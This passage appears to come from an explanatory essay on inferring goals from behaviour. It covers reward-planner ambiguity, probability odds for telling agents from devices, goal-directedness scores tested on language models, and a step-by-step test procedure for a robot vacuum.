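| Colour-inverting lens | Removes the lens, or fires at things that look yellow | Fires at yellow things | Fires at yellow things |
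| Ordinary mirror | Ignores it | Shoots out its own camera | Ignores it |

The last column matches Alexander's program in every test. The robot would behave the same way in the lens test whether it wanted to see less blue or simply fired at blue, but its behaviour would differ in the hologram and mirror tests. For Wei Dai's version, another reader suggested the idea of the robot blinding itself. A blue-tinted mirror would be a bad choice for the mirror test, because Alexander's robot would shoot at its own reflection too.

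### Why some goals always fit

More tests would never narrow the list of possible goals to one. For any fixed rule a robot follows, we can define a reward that gives one point each time the robot follows the rule. The robot then maximises this reward, as would any other device with a fixed rule, even one as simple as a toaster.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that any measure of goal-directedness has to exclude this trivial answer. Their method lets the observer base rewards only on results, such as where the robot ends up, and not on the robot's own actions. Another option is to penalise complicated rewards.

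In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations is not enough if the agent may be flawed. They split an agent's behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, well or badly. An observer sees only the result of the two together. Suppose a robot always makes the move that takes it furthest from nearby obstacles. All of these accounts fit:

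| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Being far from obstacles | Picks the best move |
| Being close to obstacles | Picks the worst move |
| One point for following the robot's actual rule | Picks the best move |
| None | Follows the robot's actual rule regardless |

These accounts predict the same movement in every situation, so no experiment on this robot can tell them apart. Choosing the simplest account doesn't help much either. The account in which the robot picks the worst move differs from the one in which it picks the best move by only two minus signs, and the accounts that refer to the robot's actual rule are hardly longer than the rule itself. An account with a sensible goal and realistic flaws also has to reproduce all of the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour, and it may be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer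 needs assumptions about how agents fall short, which observation alone can't supply.

The choice between these accounts matters when someone changes the robot. If an engineer replaced the planner with one that always picks the best move, a robot whose goal was to get close to obstacles but which had planned badly would start driving into them.

Engineers do have some of the necessary assumptions. They can measure a robot's turning circle, sensor range and battery capacity on a bench instead of guessing them from its behaviour. They also know that people rarely build planners that pick the worst move.

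A more hopeful result, from Amin and Singh (2016), is that someone who can design an agent's surroundings can in principle identify its goal if the agent observes everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new places. Few robots come close to meeting these conditions. Brooks's robot couldn't see behind a wall, and CARMEL's steering lagged behind its commands. Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved that differences between an agent's internal model and its real surroundings strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites both results.

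### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's question into a calculation. In their setup, an object moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and the observer compares two kinds of explanation for its path.

A *device* chooses each move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it. That gives 24 combinations with four possible moves each, so there are more than 100 trillion possible devices, even before allowing for random errors. An *agent* heads for one of the four balloons by the shortest route, with some share of mistakes. The method averages over all the devices and over all the agents, and works out how probable each average makes the observed path. Starting from even odds,

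P(agent given path) = P(path given agent) / (P(path given agent) + P(path given device))

| Path | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | At least tens of millions to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
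| Makes 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to a balloon produced higher odds than the direct one because it was longer and led to a balloon that was hard to reach, so it contained more evidence. The random path fitted both explanations badly, and the method could only identify the better fit of the two.

These odds depend on which agents are on the list. In another run, the object headed for one balloon, then changed course to another. The odds favoured a device by about a trillion to 1 if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 if agents could change goals. The wall-follower might not have counted as a device if "stay beside a wall" had been one of the possible goals. The odds therefore only compare the observer's explanations with one another, and all of them may be wrong.

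### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a choice between agent and device. For each candidate reward, they build a range of imaginary agents, from one that acts at random to one that always acts optimally. In between, an agent prefers better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones, in proportion to

exp(*β* × value of the action)

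where *β* sets how reliably it chooses well. They find the *β* that best predicts the real behaviour, then compare its predictions with random guessing. For a single decision,

score = average of ln P(action taken) - ln(1/*n*)

where P is the probability that the best-fitting agent gave to the action, and *n* is the number of options.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, so the average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or -0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or -0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always finds the cheese. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

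When an experiment moves objects to tell two possible goals apart, the observer therefore has to require one explanation to cover both the old and new arrangements. Suppose a lamp always stands over the cheese, and the mouse always goes there. "Cheese" and "lamp" both score 0.69. We then move the lamp to the other side, and the mouse follows it every time. If we score only the new trials, "cheese" still scores 0.69, because the mouse now always avoids it. If we score equal numbers of old and new trials together, the mouse goes to the cheese half the time, so "cheese" drops to 0 while "lamp" stays at 0.69.

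A means can look like a goal for a similar reason. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a robot can affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, its behaviour looks at least as directed towards that state as towards the outcome. If a delivery robot can reach its customers only through one door, someone reading a log of its trips might conclude that it was trying to get to the door. Opening a second door would help to show whether its goal was to reach the first door or the customers.

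They also tested the measure on a simulated robot that crosses a windy 4-by-10 grid beside a cliff to reach a goal area. The robot followed the best route under the reward its designer had set.

| Squares in the goal area | Score for the designer's reward | Score for a reward fitted to the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores are larger than the mouse's because they add up many decisions. For the last column, a neural network was used to search for the reward that best predicted the robot's behaviour. With a larger goal area, more routes succeed, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the robot was aiming for it. The robot always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicted its route better than the designer's reward. An observer would therefore infer a narrower goal than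 the one the robot was built to pursue. Blocking the nearest squares would distinguish the two goals, if the robot could then work out a new route.

In a test with robots that made 10 per cent of their moves at random, the designer's reward scored only 2.4, while the fitted reward scored 26.1. This is probably because the imaginary agents rarely make serious mistakes, whereas the real robots were as likely to make one at the cliff's edge as to make a mistake anywhere else. Wrong assumptions about a robot's errors can make its true reward look like a poor explanation of its behaviour, the danger Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

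MacDermott and colleagues admit that their measure covers only the situations the robot visits, so two nearly identical robots can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the grid.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One objection is that if there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way for a mouse to get cheese as any other. But MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the mouse a score of 0 in that case, which is reasonable if we read the score as they recommend, as a measure of evidence.

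Their objection that no experiment can settle every detail of a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or just an end to its hunger, and we can always add another condition. They also describe two mice, one of which might be moving away from the cheese as a bluff, so that its goal depends on what it expects the other to do. They are right, but to predict a robot's behaviour we need only the details that affect what it does where it will work. If a warehouse stocks only one kind of box, it doesn't matter whether the robot would also fetch another kind.

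### Can't or won't

A robot that delivers few parcels may not be pursuing deliveries, or it may have a weak gripper. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring ability first:

goal-directedness = (actual result - random result) / (best result with the same abilities - random result)

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, full use of its abilities would give 18, and it achieves 17. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 2/3. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

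Researchers tested eight language models in spring 2025 on tasks with simulated blocks. Each measurement of a block's height had a typical error of 10 per cent, so a good estimate required several measurements. They first asked the models only to estimate a height, then made this the first step of a larger task. Every model took fewer measurements per block in the larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower without doing so. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

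Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing something else, such as finishing quickly, which its developers may have trained it to do. A low score shows that the stated goal is an incomplete description of what the model is pursuing, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open language model, move through grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. This rules out descriptions of its behaviour such as "tends to go up and to the right".

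Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. In another set of grids, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. A model with no pull towards keys would take each path about half the time, unless it already favoured one for some other reason. "Goes to the goal square" therefore describes the model's behaviour well but leaves out a pull towards keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games.

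The team also addressed the decoy problem by training a second program to read the model's internal activity and reconstruct its map of the walls, the goal and its own position. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on this reconstructed map, so many of its errors may have come from a bad map rather than a different goal. However, some matches would occur by chance, since there are only four possible moves. The team also couldn't reliably change the model's moves by altering the activity they had read.

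### A procedure for an unknown robot

Take the robot vacuum cleaner that circles a table leg for ten minutes. An engineer without its wiring could proceed as follows.

1. Write down several rival descriptions. At least one should be a plain rule with no goal, and at least one should combine a sensible goal with faulty information. Here the cleaner might follow any edge at a fixed distance, be cleaning a dirty patch, or be looking for its dock after losing track of its position.
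2. Check its abilities separately. If its dirt sensor is broken or it can't turn left, some descriptions need changing before the tests begin.
3. Find changes to the surroundings for which the descriptions predict different results, and make one change at a time.

| Change | Follows edges | Cleans a dirty patch | Looks for its dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor around the leg by hand | Keeps circling | Leaves | Keeps circling |
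| Put the dock where the cleaner can detect it | Keeps circling | Keeps circling | Drives to the dock |

4. Give each prediction a probability before the run. Suppose one description gives a 90 per cent chance that the cleaner keeps circling, another gives 50 per cent, and it keeps circling in nine runs out of ten. The result is then about 40 times as probable under the first description. All runs should count towards the comparison, including those from before the change.
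5. Repeat the tests with a full and a nearly empty battery, and after different kinds of recent activity. Timers and slowly changing internal levels can make the same robot behave differently in the same place.
6. Use the best description to predict what the robot will do somewhere new, and write the prediction down before trying it. If the cleaner follows edges, it should circle a pillar in an unfamiliar hall and trace the walls of an empty room. If it drives straight across the empty room and parks in the middle, all three descriptions are wrong or incomplete, and the engineer has to go back to the first step.
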